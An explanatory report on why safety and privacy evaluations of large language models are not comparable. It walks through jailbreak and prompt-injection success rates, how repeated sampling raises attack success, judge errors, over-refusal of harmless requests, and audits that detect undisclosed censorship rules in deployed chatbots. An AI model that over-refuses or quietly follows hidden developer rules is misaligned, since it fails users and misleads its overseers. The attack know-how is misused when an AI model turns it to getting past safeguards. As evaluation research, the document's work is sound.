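# Why tests of alignment and privacy methods for large language models are not standardised, and what that means for deployment

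## The methods, and what a standard test of them would have to fix

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet. A model trained this way can produce abuse, falsehoods or dangerous instructions, and it can repeat personal details from its training text or from what users type into it. Developers use alignment methods to make a model behave as they intend. They use privacy-preserving methods to limit what the model, or the company running it, reveals about people in the training data or in users' inputs.

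A hospital or bank that wants to use such a model would like to know how well these methods work. Researchers do test them, but with different data, attacks and scoring rules, so published figures are often not comparable. Knowing what each method is meant to achieve, and against whom, helps explain why.

### Alignment methods

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, IBM Research, 2025) sorts alignment methods by whether they act on the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output), the finished answer, or the input.

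Preference training changes the model's parameters. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers with a high predicted preference. Safety fine-tuning changes the parameters more directly, by continuing to train the model on harmful requests paired with the replies the developer wants, usually refusals. In both cases the developer claims that the model itself now behaves better with ordinary users and, to some extent, with people who try to get past the training by disguising a harmful request (a "jailbreak"). The claim does not cover what the model does after someone with a copy of it trains it further.

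Correction and filtering leave the model unchanged. A second program reads the answer, and sometimes the request, and blocks or rewrites what it classifies as harmful. The operator's claim is therefore about the whole service, because users see only what the filter lets through. Someone running a private copy of the model can leave the filter off. Filtering also adds delay. The method that needs the fewest resources is to put instructions or worked examples into the model's input. This requires no training, but Azmat and colleagues describe its effect as limited in scope and consistency.

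None of these methods comes with a proof. Each claim made for them is about how often something happens, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which requests are counted and who sends them.

### Privacy-preserving methods

Privacy methods differ in whose data they protect. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes between protecting the training data, protecting users' queries, and protecting both. Most methods protect only the training data or only the queries.

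Differentially private training protects training data. At each training step, the developer caps how far any single example can move the parameters and adds random noise. This puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what the training produces, with the strictness given by two numbers, epsilon and delta. The limit holds against anyone who examines the finished model, however much they already know. The method does not protect what users type into the model, such as the symptoms a patient describes to a chatbot.

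Removing personal data from text can serve either purpose. Software finds names, addresses and identity numbers and deletes or replaces them, before training or before a query leaves the user's organisation. The claim is that this makes it harder for a reader of the cleaned text, or a user of a model trained on it, to identify anyone. How much harder depends on how much identifying information remains in the text.

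In unlearning, the developer alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data, for instance because a person has asked for deletion. The minimum claim is that the data is protected from someone who queries the altered model. A stronger claim is that it is also protected from someone who has the model's parameters and tries to recover it.

In federated training, several organisations train one model together. Each keeps its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* that, in one such system, a malicious server may still extract private data from the updates. Encrypted computation, and hardware that seals data off from the machine's owner, protect data from the company doing the computing, but neither limits what the finished model may later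 repeat to its users. For example, a group of hospitals could train a chatbot under perfect encryption and still release one that repeats patient records.

A result for one method is rarely evidence about another, because the tests differ so much. The tables in Chen and colleagues' survey list a test on company emails, scored by text overlap and accuracy, for one method that edits private associations out of a model. They list accuracy on datasets such as film and restaurant reviews for a federated system, and running time for a study of sealed hardware. Accuracy and running time measure how the protection affects performance, but not how much information leaks.

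### From a metric to a standard

People who write about testing use several distinct terms interchangeably. A metric is a rule that turns results into a number, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A dataset is the collection of test items. A benchmark joins a dataset to a metric so that different people can report scores on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation", from the choice of items and the wording of prompts to the scoring of outputs. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has approved and that contracts and laws can refer to.

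An evaluation framework falls between a protocol and a formal standard. In the strict sense, it is an agreement on the target quantity, the test data, the threat model, the procedure, the scoring rule and the reporting of uncertainty. Many writers use the term more loosely. *Beyond Benchmark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to software with stores of datasets and models, a prompting module, metrics, experiment tracking and a leaderboard. Such software makes a test easier to repeat, but its user still has to decide what to measure. The AI Alliance's *Glossary of Terms* has separate entries for benchmark, dataset, evaluation and evaluation framework, with a warning that some of its terms are not standard. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and invited comment on the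 definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### One comparison, taken apart

Azmat and colleagues report scores that seem to settle whether one model refuses more harmful requests than another. They sent 313 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to several small open models and scored the answers from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (maximally harmful). Meta's Llama-3-8B-instruct averaged 0.02, and Mistral-7B-instruct, from the French company Mistral, averaged 0.665. Both models are old now, but the reasoning does not depend on their age.

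The target quantity is the property that the tester wants to estimate. Here the claim is about refusal, but the score measures harm in the answer, so a model that replies with useless rambling scores as safe even though it has not refused. This may well have happened in the same experiment, because the untuned version of the Mistral model scored 0.390, better than the version tuned to follow instructions. Refusal is also an ambiguous target. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, finds that metrics for refusal and compliance reward different things: turning down harmful requests, not turning down safe ones, abstaining when unsure, or keeping to professional ethics. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first and fail the second completely.

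A standard test would also have to fix the test data. A benchmark's name does not specify its items. *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of safety evaluation by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), lists StrongREJECT with 346 items, but the IBM team used 313. The mix of harm categories also affects the score. Llama's average of 0.02 comes almost entirely from two of the six categories, non-violent crime (0.063) and disinformation (0.052), with the other four at 0.002 or below. A test of only non-violent crime and disinformation would have given it a score nearly three times as high.

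A threat model specifies who the attacker is and what access, effort and goal they have. The two scores come from undisguised requests with no attacker, so they describe how the models respond to a user who asks plainly for something forbidden. Azmat and colleagues also tested disguised requests, in code or with instructions not to refuse, but their table of those results does not include either of these two instruct models.

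The procedure includes the hidden instructions that come before the user's text, the settings that control randomness, and the number of tries. The International Network advises that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for both models, but that the way evaluators prompt each model may depend on their aim. To learn the best a model can do, evaluators may need a different prompt from the one that suits the other model. This advice concerns tests of ability. The choice needs at least as much care in tests of refusals, because the operator usually writes the hidden instructions and can change them.

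What an average score means depends on the scoring rule. A mean of 0.665 could come from two thirds of the answers being fully harmful and the rest harmless, or from every answer being fairly harmful, and a buyer would want to know which. The results of privacy tests also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose an assistant has access to a medical record with five private details and repeats one of them. Under the three metrics in *Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models* (2025), the leakage ratio for that record is 20 per cent, and the attack counts as a success on the measure of any leakage but a failure on the measure of complete leakage.

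The last element is uncertainty. Azmat and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, but one can work out rough ones. If the 313 requests are a random draw from all such requests, the 95 per cent margin around Mistral's 0.665 is at most about 0.05 either way, so the gap to Llama is far too large to be chance. The same table gives IBM's own Granite-3.3-8B-instruct a score of 0.025. Llama's margin is up to about 0.016, three times the difference between the two scores, so the published averages are not enough to rank Llama above Granite. These margins cover only chance in which requests were in the test, not mistakes by the scorer. NIST's report AI 800-3 proposes a fuller statistical treatment. It estimates generalised accuracy, meaning performance on the wider pool of questions that the test items represent, as well as how difficult each item is and where the variation in results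 comes from.

On these 313 undisguised requests, Mistral's answers were much more harmful than Llama's on this scorer's scale. That is a narrower claim than the one at the start. It is still useful, but it does not show which model refuses more in general.

### Many benchmarks, no agreement

Many safety benchmarks exist, but there is no agreement on which to use, how to run them or what their scores mean, a problem Solanke calls "fragmentation rather than scarcity". Solanke counts 195 released between 2018 and 2026, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210. Solanke's catalogue classes only 7 of its 195 as popular, 165 are in English only, and 137 have stale code repositories. The catalogue has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and Solanke acknowledges that a systematic count of metric names with conflicting meanings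 is still to be done, but the examples are easy to check. "Safety score", for instance, means strict non-leakage of forbidden information in one benchmark and a weighted measure of medical safety in another.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar view from the literature on safety testing. They write that researchers have not agreed on how to conduct specific safety evaluations and implement the same kinds of test differently. They say that even attack success rate, roughly the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the unwanted answer, has no clear and specific method of measurement. They conclude that this makes work hard to compare across researchers and casts doubt on the reliability of the results. The datasets they list contain between 160 and 425,000 items and cover between 3 and 66 safety dimensions. They call for a universal evaluation system but admit that it may be an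 unlikely goal.

Wang and colleagues argue that general knowledge and professional skills have well-established benchmarks, while alignment has "no strict benchmarks", only tools that give some coverage and often rely on another AI model as the judge. Part of the reason is surely that whether a model "behaves as intended" depends on whose intentions count, whereas a mathematics question has an answer. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, observe that companies and governments have each written their own definitions of a trustworthy model, and that these are fragmented and sometimes conflict. Without a shared target quantity, the other five elements of a standard test cannot be fixed.

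Privacy researchers report a similar gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) calls evaluating privacy "a persistent challenge". Official guidance is new and mostly concerns other topics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's document leaves out refusal testing and any measurement of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, which together make up most of alignment.

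There is a decent argument for having several frameworks rather than one. A drone controller and a legal assistant can fail in different ways, and Liu and colleagues themselves note that requirements differ between fields. But each framework should still have its six elements written down, so that readers of a published score don't have to guess at them.

### IBM's attempt at a common test

Azmat and colleagues built their framework to make alignment methods of different types comparable. They argue that researchers usually judge each type by metrics tailored to it, and focus on the quality of answers while neglecting speed, resistance to attack and differences in how the methods operate. Their framework evaluates methods on four dimensions. Alignment detection is whether a method can recognise a harmful answer. Alignment quality is whether a panel of judge models prefers the method's corrected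 answer to the original. Efficiency is the time and memory the method uses. Robustness and safety is how harmful the answers remain, with and without an attack.

Even within one framework, the team could not test all the methods in the same way. Two of the correction models did not give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer was harmful, because their developers had trained them to rewrite answers, so the team inferred a verdict from how much each one changed the text. The judges also agreed only modestly on quality. One panel scored 0.28 and the other 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

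The results show that the choice of dimension can reverse the ranking of correction models. IBM's own model, granite-aligner, did best on quality. On average, the first panel preferred its corrections to the original answers at least 98 per cent of the time on every dataset, against 89 to 95 per cent for w2s-aligner and 33 to 63 per cent for ethical-aligner. It was also the fastest, partly because it is much smaller. On robustness, the order was reversed. Averaged over plain requests and requests disguised in four ways, harm scores across three base models were 0.050 to 0.060 with ethical-aligner, 0.056 to 0.078 with w2s-aligner and 0.132 to 0.270 with granite-aligner.

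A plausible explanation is that granite-aligner rewrites only the answers it flags as harmful, and on one of the detection datasets it caught only 67 per cent of the harmful answers. An unchanged answer cannot be better than the original, so the quality score probably covers only corrected answers, whereas the harm score covers every answer the user would see. Azmat and colleagues say that they have no single index to combine the four dimensions, and that even normalised scores might not represent the same level of performance. A buyer with these tables would still have to decide whether good corrections matter more than fewer missed harms.

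## Attack success rate is several different quantities

Researchers who test refusals against jailbreaks usually publish a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. It looks easier to read than IBM's four dimensions, but one published rate could be nearly three times another without either attack being better, because the researchers counted different things. Judges also make mistakes about which answers are harmful, but the rates could differ this much even if they never did.

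### A condition for comparing two rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an observed attack success rate like a survival rate in a clinical trial, as an estimate for a wider population. The target quantity is the probability that the attack would succeed on a request drawn from the whole population of requests the tester cares about. To define it, the tester has to state what counts as success, which population the requests come from, what the attacker can use, and how to combine the results of several attempts at one request into a single verdict.

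They give two conditions for comparing two rates meaningfully. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two target quantities would make sense even if both were known exactly. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own target quantity. This second condition fails if the judge makes errors or some of the "harmful" requests are harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. The new treatment has an advantage because its patients are followed for a shorter period. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but would not remove that advantage. Chouldechova's team finds that jailbreak researchers make very similar comparisons.

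Identical procedures do not guarantee a fair comparison, and they are not always needed for one. A test for toxic speech in English and French, for example, needs different material for each language but can use the same definition of toxic speech for both.

### The best of 392 answers against a single answer

The paper's central case is a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues of their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with an established one called GCG. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG on Meta's Llama 2 13B-Chat, and concluded that theirs was more effective. These figures are useful as an example of measurement, but Llama 2 is now an old model and they don't show how safe current models are.

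For GCG, Huang and colleagues generated one answer to each request and judged it. For their own attack, they generated 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and judged only the one a scoring model picked as most promising. So GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while the 0.89 for their own attack estimates, roughly, how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful.

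A short calculation shows how much difference this can make. Let p be the probability that one answer to a particular request is harmful. The probability that it is harmless is 1 − p. If the answers are independent of one another, the probability that K answers are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, so the probability of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1 per cent when K = 1 and about 98 per cent (1 − 0.99^392) when K = 392. Even at p = 0.001, an attacker who just repeats the request 392 times has about a 32 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

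The published figures do not show whether Generation Exploitation is a weaker attack than GCG. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request and produced a candidate attack at every step. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of those candidates and counting a success if any of them works.

They also tested how much of the high rate came from repetition, by drawing 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each setting. On the 13B model, the single-answer rate stayed at about 0.2 under all settings except the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

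An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The single-answer rate and the best-of-49 rate are then both 20 per cent. If at a higher temperature the 20 easy requests each succeed 80 per cent of the time and the 80 hard ones 5 per cent, the single-answer rate is still 20 per cent, but the best-of-49 rate rises to about 94 per cent.

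A second case concerns the baseline, which is how often unaltered requests succeed. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks across eight models, making about 50 attempts per request with each jailbreak but only one with the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 50 answers to each. At least one answer succeeded for 83 per cent of requests, compared with the 31 per cent that Chu and colleagues had reported from one attempt. On that model, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent, and most of the others below 60 per cent.

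The 0.83 is only roughly comparable with the 0.88, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues. They also set the temperature to 2.0, twice the highest value in Huang and colleagues' original experiments, so the result might depend on the high temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it does not in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. Their main automated judge found no successes when the model gave one answer per request, but when it gave 100, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put that figure at about 42 per cent.

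A study that allows its attack 50 attempts should also allow 50 attempts at the same request without the attack. Otherwise, readers cannot tell how much of the success came from the attack and how much from repeated attempts.

### Single and repeated attempts on recent models

The number of attempts matters just as much for recent models. Most published figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from one such test in the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with Opus 5. With one attempt, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1 per cent of the time. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.9 per cent against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and 2.0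 per cent against Opus 5.

Now suppose that OpenAI had published only its one-attempt figure and Anthropic only its 15-attempt figures. A buyer would see 3.1 per cent for Sol and 5.9 per cent for Sonnet 5, and might reasonably choose Sol. At 15 attempts each, Sol is more than three times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5. (The comparison appears in Anthropic's own document and favours Anthropic's models, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat it. The arithmetic does not depend on who is right.)

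Testers have to measure the success rate over many attempts, because the formula above does not reliably predict it from the one-attempt rate. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a test by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. With p = 0.047, the formula gives 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99 per cent for 100, which is far too high. The formula applies to one request with a fixed probability of success, whereas 4.7 per cent is an average over cases, probably including many in which the attack almost never works. Repeated attempts may also not be independent.

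Not all developers do this. In a mid-2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave injection results for Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

The rate also depends on the environment the model is working in. VentureBeat describes tests of the earlier Opus 4.6 without additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, attacks failed in all 200 attempts. When the model was operating a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th.

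### Best, average and combined rates

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers can summarise results across those settings in several ways, any of which could appear in a paper as "the attack success rate". In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran nine configurations of the PAIR attack against Mistral-7B, an older open model, using 100 requests. The average configuration succeeded on 39.7 per cent of requests and the best one on 69 per cent. For 88 per cent of requests, at least one of the nine succeeded. With 36 configurations of another attack, the corresponding figures were 15.9, 81 and 100 per cent.

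Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish all three. For someone defending a service, the combined rate seems the most relevant, because a real attacker can try every configuration. The average is harder to interpret because it depends on which configurations the researchers included. Fifteen of the 36 configurations failed on every request, and leaving them out would raise the average from 16 to 27 per cent with no change in the model or the attack.

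The names that researchers give these quantities are little help. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means success by at least one of several attacks in one well-known paper, and the success rate of the single best attack in another. They describe further differences that one label can hide:

- whether the researchers tuned the attack on the same requests they then tested it on
- whether they used one wording for every request or tailored it to each
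- whether they developed the attack on the target model or on a different one

Reportedly, definitions of attack success rate in the literature are often ambiguous, and published code often omits the calculation. Unless the original researchers kept very detailed logs, nobody can correct the figures afterwards.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same weakness, even within a single paper. If a model fails more often on requests about crime than on requests about hate speech, the crime requests may be easier to get past the model. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's in another. Llama's relatively high score for non-violent crime in IBM's test shows a weak point only if the requests in each category match what real users ask.

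### Sample size

Two attack success rates that measure the same quantity can still differ by chance. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The observed rate is 0.5, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.417 to 0.583, assuming the 150 requests are a fair sample of the population of interest.

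Many tests are smaller than that. Commonly used safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only some of them to save computing time. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. In many cases the researchers explained little or nothing about how they chose them. The table applies the standard formula to those four sizes.

| Requests tested | 95 per cent margin around a rate of 50 per cent | Gap between two such rates that chance would rarely exceed |
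|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 15 points either way | 22 points |
| 50 | about 14 points | 20 points |
| 100 | about 10 points | 14 points |
| 159 | about 8 points | 11 points |

The last column assumes that each attack was tested on its own random set of requests. If both were tested on the same requests, a somewhat smaller gap would be convincing. Each attack would need roughly 770 requests for a gap of five points to be convincing.

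Publishing intervals takes almost no extra work once the test is complete. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models against attacks over several turns of conversation, gives a 95 per cent interval for every score in its main table and advises readers to look at the intervals before the scores. Beyer and colleagues say that publishing intervals is still rare.

An interval is just as useful when an attack never succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a test in which attacks on Anthropic's model failed in all 129 browser scenarios. The usual textbook formula, which comes from the central limit theorem, would give a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues against relying on that formula for tests this small. If the true success rate were 2.3 per cent, a test of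 129 independent scenarios would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, so the result, though very good, cannot rule out a rate of one in fifty.

### Implementation, budget and decoding

Beyer and colleagues also show how much small technical choices can change the success rate. They ran GCG on 100 requests against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using several versions of the setup that a careful researcher might have written. The versions differed in the template that marks where the user's text begins, the numerical precision of the model's parameters, and the rule for which characters the attack could use. The attack succeeded on 71 to 85 per cent of requests, depending on the version. It succeeded on 47 per cent without the model's usual hidden instructions (its system prompt).

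The range from 71 to 85 per cent calls for some caution by the same paper's standards. With 100 requests, a gap of 14 points is about the most that chance would ordinarily produce between two independent tests, and these are the highest and lowest of five results. Using the same 100 requests each time reduces the noise, but it is hard to say by how much because the table has no confidence intervals. The fall to 47 per cent is much too large to be chance. The gap in another of the paper's experiments is also much too large, with GCG succeeding on 91 per cent of requests against Llama 2 when the software handled one invisible space character correctly and 63 per cent when it did not.

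Budgets vary as well. Most papers give results for one budget, typically the one that produced the highest success rate the researchers could reach with their resources. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the budget can reverse a ranking. Against Vicuna-7B, another old open model, an attack called rewriting succeeded on 64 per cent of requests with up to 25 answers for each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32 per cent with one answer. When both were allowed at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16 per cent and DeepInception rose to 66 per cent.

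Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce with 50 requests. But Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once and claim no statistical significance. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the reversal may not be due entirely to the number of answers.

Two attacks allowed the same number of answers can still differ in effort. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG at its default settings runs the target model forward 256,000 times per request, while PAIR uses up to 60,000 forward passes, half of them on a second model that writes the attacks. They recommend holding either effort or success rate fixed when comparing attacks. Comparisons using the standard success rate fix neither. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, the rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole budget.

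Most researchers also test with deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next fragment of text. Chatbots normally pick with some randomness. Beyer and colleagues argue that deterministic tests therefore make models look safer than they are in use.

The evidence for this is mixed for single-answer rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this rate changed little on Llama 2 13B at ordinary temperatures. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found shifts of at most 18 points between temperatures of 0 and 1, in no consistent direction. The stronger objection to deterministic decoding is that it cannot show what happens when someone asks the same question again, because it is meant to give the same answer every time.

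Responses to individual requests vary more than one would expect from the averages. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied for 7.8 per cent of requests at temperature 0, which is nominally deterministic, and for 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. Classifying a request from a single answer gave the wrong result 7.6 per cent of the time.

### How much noise a field can tolerate

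Beyer and colleagues present arguments against their own position, two of which concern whether any of this needs fixing.

One argument for small datasets is that they take less compute, which lets people test ideas quickly. An attack may need hundreds of thousands of model runs for every request, so larger datasets would make the research harder for university groups. Fifty requests can be enough to show that an attack has a large effect. Beyer and colleagues also cite work showing that 100 carefully selected questions can approximate a model's score on a knowledge test of more than 15,000 questions.

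Their reanalysis of a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues shows where the cost argument holds and where it fails. That paper claimed that OpenAI's o1 improved on existing models in two ways at once, by refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts behind one of its charts and compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Both models are now old.)

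In the chart, o1 correctly refused 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude refused 247. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Of 250 harmless requests, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 12 times in a hundred. The public datasets were therefore large enough to support the half of the claim about harmful requests but not the half about harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues still accept the overall finding because Guan and colleagues also had larger internal datasets.

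So small tests are a sensible way to look for large effects. The result about 100 questions is only partly reassuring, because those questions were carefully chosen to represent the full set, whereas many of the subsets in jailbreak papers have no documented selection rule. The cost argument also doesn't justify comparing 0.89 with 0.31, because even with ten thousand requests, one figure would come from the best of 392 answers and the other from a single answer.

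The other argument is that fields advance despite bad metrics. Image generation improved rapidly while researchers were criticising its standard metrics for bias and for disagreeing with human perception. Monteuuis and colleagues' jailbreak results give this argument some support. The success rates they measured changed by 12 to 30 percentage points depending on how many repeated checks an attack had to pass, but the attacks' ranking stayed the same. But their test set had only ten requests, so each request accounted for ten points.

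A ranking of attacks may well survive noise that affects them all similarly, but it is much less likely to survive a change that helps one and hurts another, as Nguyen and colleagues' change of budget did. Research on attacks that fool image classifiers may also be a better precedent than image generation. For years, other researchers broke new defences against these attacks soon after publication. Beyer and colleagues say that results became more reliable once the field adopted precise threat models, common datasets and public leaderboards. They still consider the underlying problem largely unsolved after a decade, and blame this partly on faulty evaluations.

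Noisy metrics may be good enough for research but not for a hospital or bank. A researcher choosing between two ideas may only need to know which one works better. A hospital about to give patients a chatbot needs to know roughly how often someone could get a forbidden answer out of it, and after how many attempts. Even a stable ranking of attacks does not contain that information.

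## Who decides that an answer is harmful

To learn how often someone could get a forbidden answer out of its chatbot, the hospital needs somebody to read the answers and decide which ones are forbidden. In most published tests another language model does this, because paying people to read thousands of answers costs too much. The judging model may use a definition of harm that the hospital does not share, or it may apply the right definition badly.

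### Definitions of harm

Beyer and colleagues argue that no definition of harm is universally valid, because ethical guidelines and social norms differ between communities. They want researchers to use a narrower measure, which is how hard it is to make a model depart from what its developer intended. Building a separate test set for every developer's rules is not feasible, so they propose that shared datasets contain only requests that most or all developers consider harmful. AdvBench, a popular dataset with this aim, still includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. If a developer allows its model to answer those questions, the model gets a worse score for answering them as intended.

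Testing only undisputed cases makes comparisons between developers fairer, but it leaves out many of the cases that a buyer needs to know about. A hospital probably worries less about bomb-making than about what its chatbot tells patients about medication doses, and developers' policies on that may well differ.

Most jailbreak researchers treat refusing a harmful request as safe and complying with it as unsafe, although Chouldechova and colleagues note that others increasingly question this. If someone asks how many painkillers would be dangerous, the best answer might give the limit and say where to get urgent help, but a judge that checks only for refusals would count that answer as a failure. A definition can also be precise but bad. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus".

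Researchers seldom state their criteria in full, and small choices can change the results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judging methods, counts answers that human readers labelled "partially successful" as successes. Other researchers could reasonably count them as failures and get a lower success rate from the same answers.

A definition of good behaviour also has to cover over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues find that papers on defences rarely deal with it thoroughly, and that many report only scores for general ability. This can hide a large rise in refusals. Suppose a filter cuts harmful answers to harmful requests from 10 to 2 per cent, but raises refusals of harmless requests from 2 to 20 per cent. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then in 100,000 requests the filter prevents 8 harmful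 answers and refuses about 18,000 more harmless requests. That might be a good trade if the harmful answers would help someone build a bioweapon, but a terrible one if they are rude jokes.

Testing for over-refusal takes little work, because it needs only one answer to each request and no attack, but good requests are hard to find. XSTest has clearly harmless ones, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop, but it is small. Another dataset includes a request for an email resembling a phishing attempt, supposedly to help the user understand the warning signs. A developer might reasonably want its model to refuse that request.

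### Harmless requests in a test of harm

Even with a good definition, the test requests may not fit it. Junjie Chu and colleagues used 160 requests to compare 17 jailbreaks. Without any jailbreak, models gave answers that counted as harmful to between 31 and 52 per cent of the requests at the first attempt, and to as many as 80 to 94 per cent in categories such as adult content. With rates this high, either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful.

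Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that the providers' policies did not clearly forbid. The adult content category includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. The researchers compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

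A recurring problem is that the requests ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, without telling it to do so. One asks whether it can provide persuasive scripts for calling constituents during a campaign. Llama 3 replied with a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name, office and district. OpenAI's policy prohibited campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", and a generic template probably does not fit that description.

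Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. If only one of the ten requests clearly asks for something banned, that figure is poor evidence of whether the models comply with the ban. The same problem affects the 83 per cent success rate that Chouldechova's own team obtained by repeating the 160 requests unaltered, since some of the questions and answers counted as successes were probably harmless.

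The sorting of the ten requests into one, seven and two is also a single team's judgement. Seven were borderline, which suggests that the policy was vague as well as the requests. OpenAI has since changed the policy several times, so an answer could violate one version and be acceptable under the next.

### Comparing models without a correct answer

If nobody can agree on the correct answer, an auditor can instead check whether one model behaves differently from the others, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) propose in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They are concerned about rules that a company builds into its model for its own reasons without announcing them, such as a rule to avoid criticising the company.

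The auditor picks a target model, a set of baseline models from different companies and a suspect topic, then asks all the models the same questions. The first measure uses software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings, and calculates how far the target's answers lie from the rest. The second uses a judge model to score every answer on a scale from factual objectivity to open censorship. If the target scores 6 on a question and the median of the other models is 2, its deviation is 4. The target's result is its median deviation over all the questions, and a statistical test checks whether this is larger than the baseline models' own deviation.

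Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked eight models 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1, used through its Chinese developer's own service, deviated significantly from the others. The same model hosted by Amazon did not, and neither version stood out on 100 questions about American politics. On 50 questions about Meta, the company's own chatbot deviated, but the open version of its underlying model, Llama 4, did not. These contrasts are good evidence of a real effect, because a general difference in ability or writing style should show up on every topic and every host. As a further check, the researchers trained a small model on increasing proportions of DeepSeek's answers, and its measured deviation rose with the proportion.

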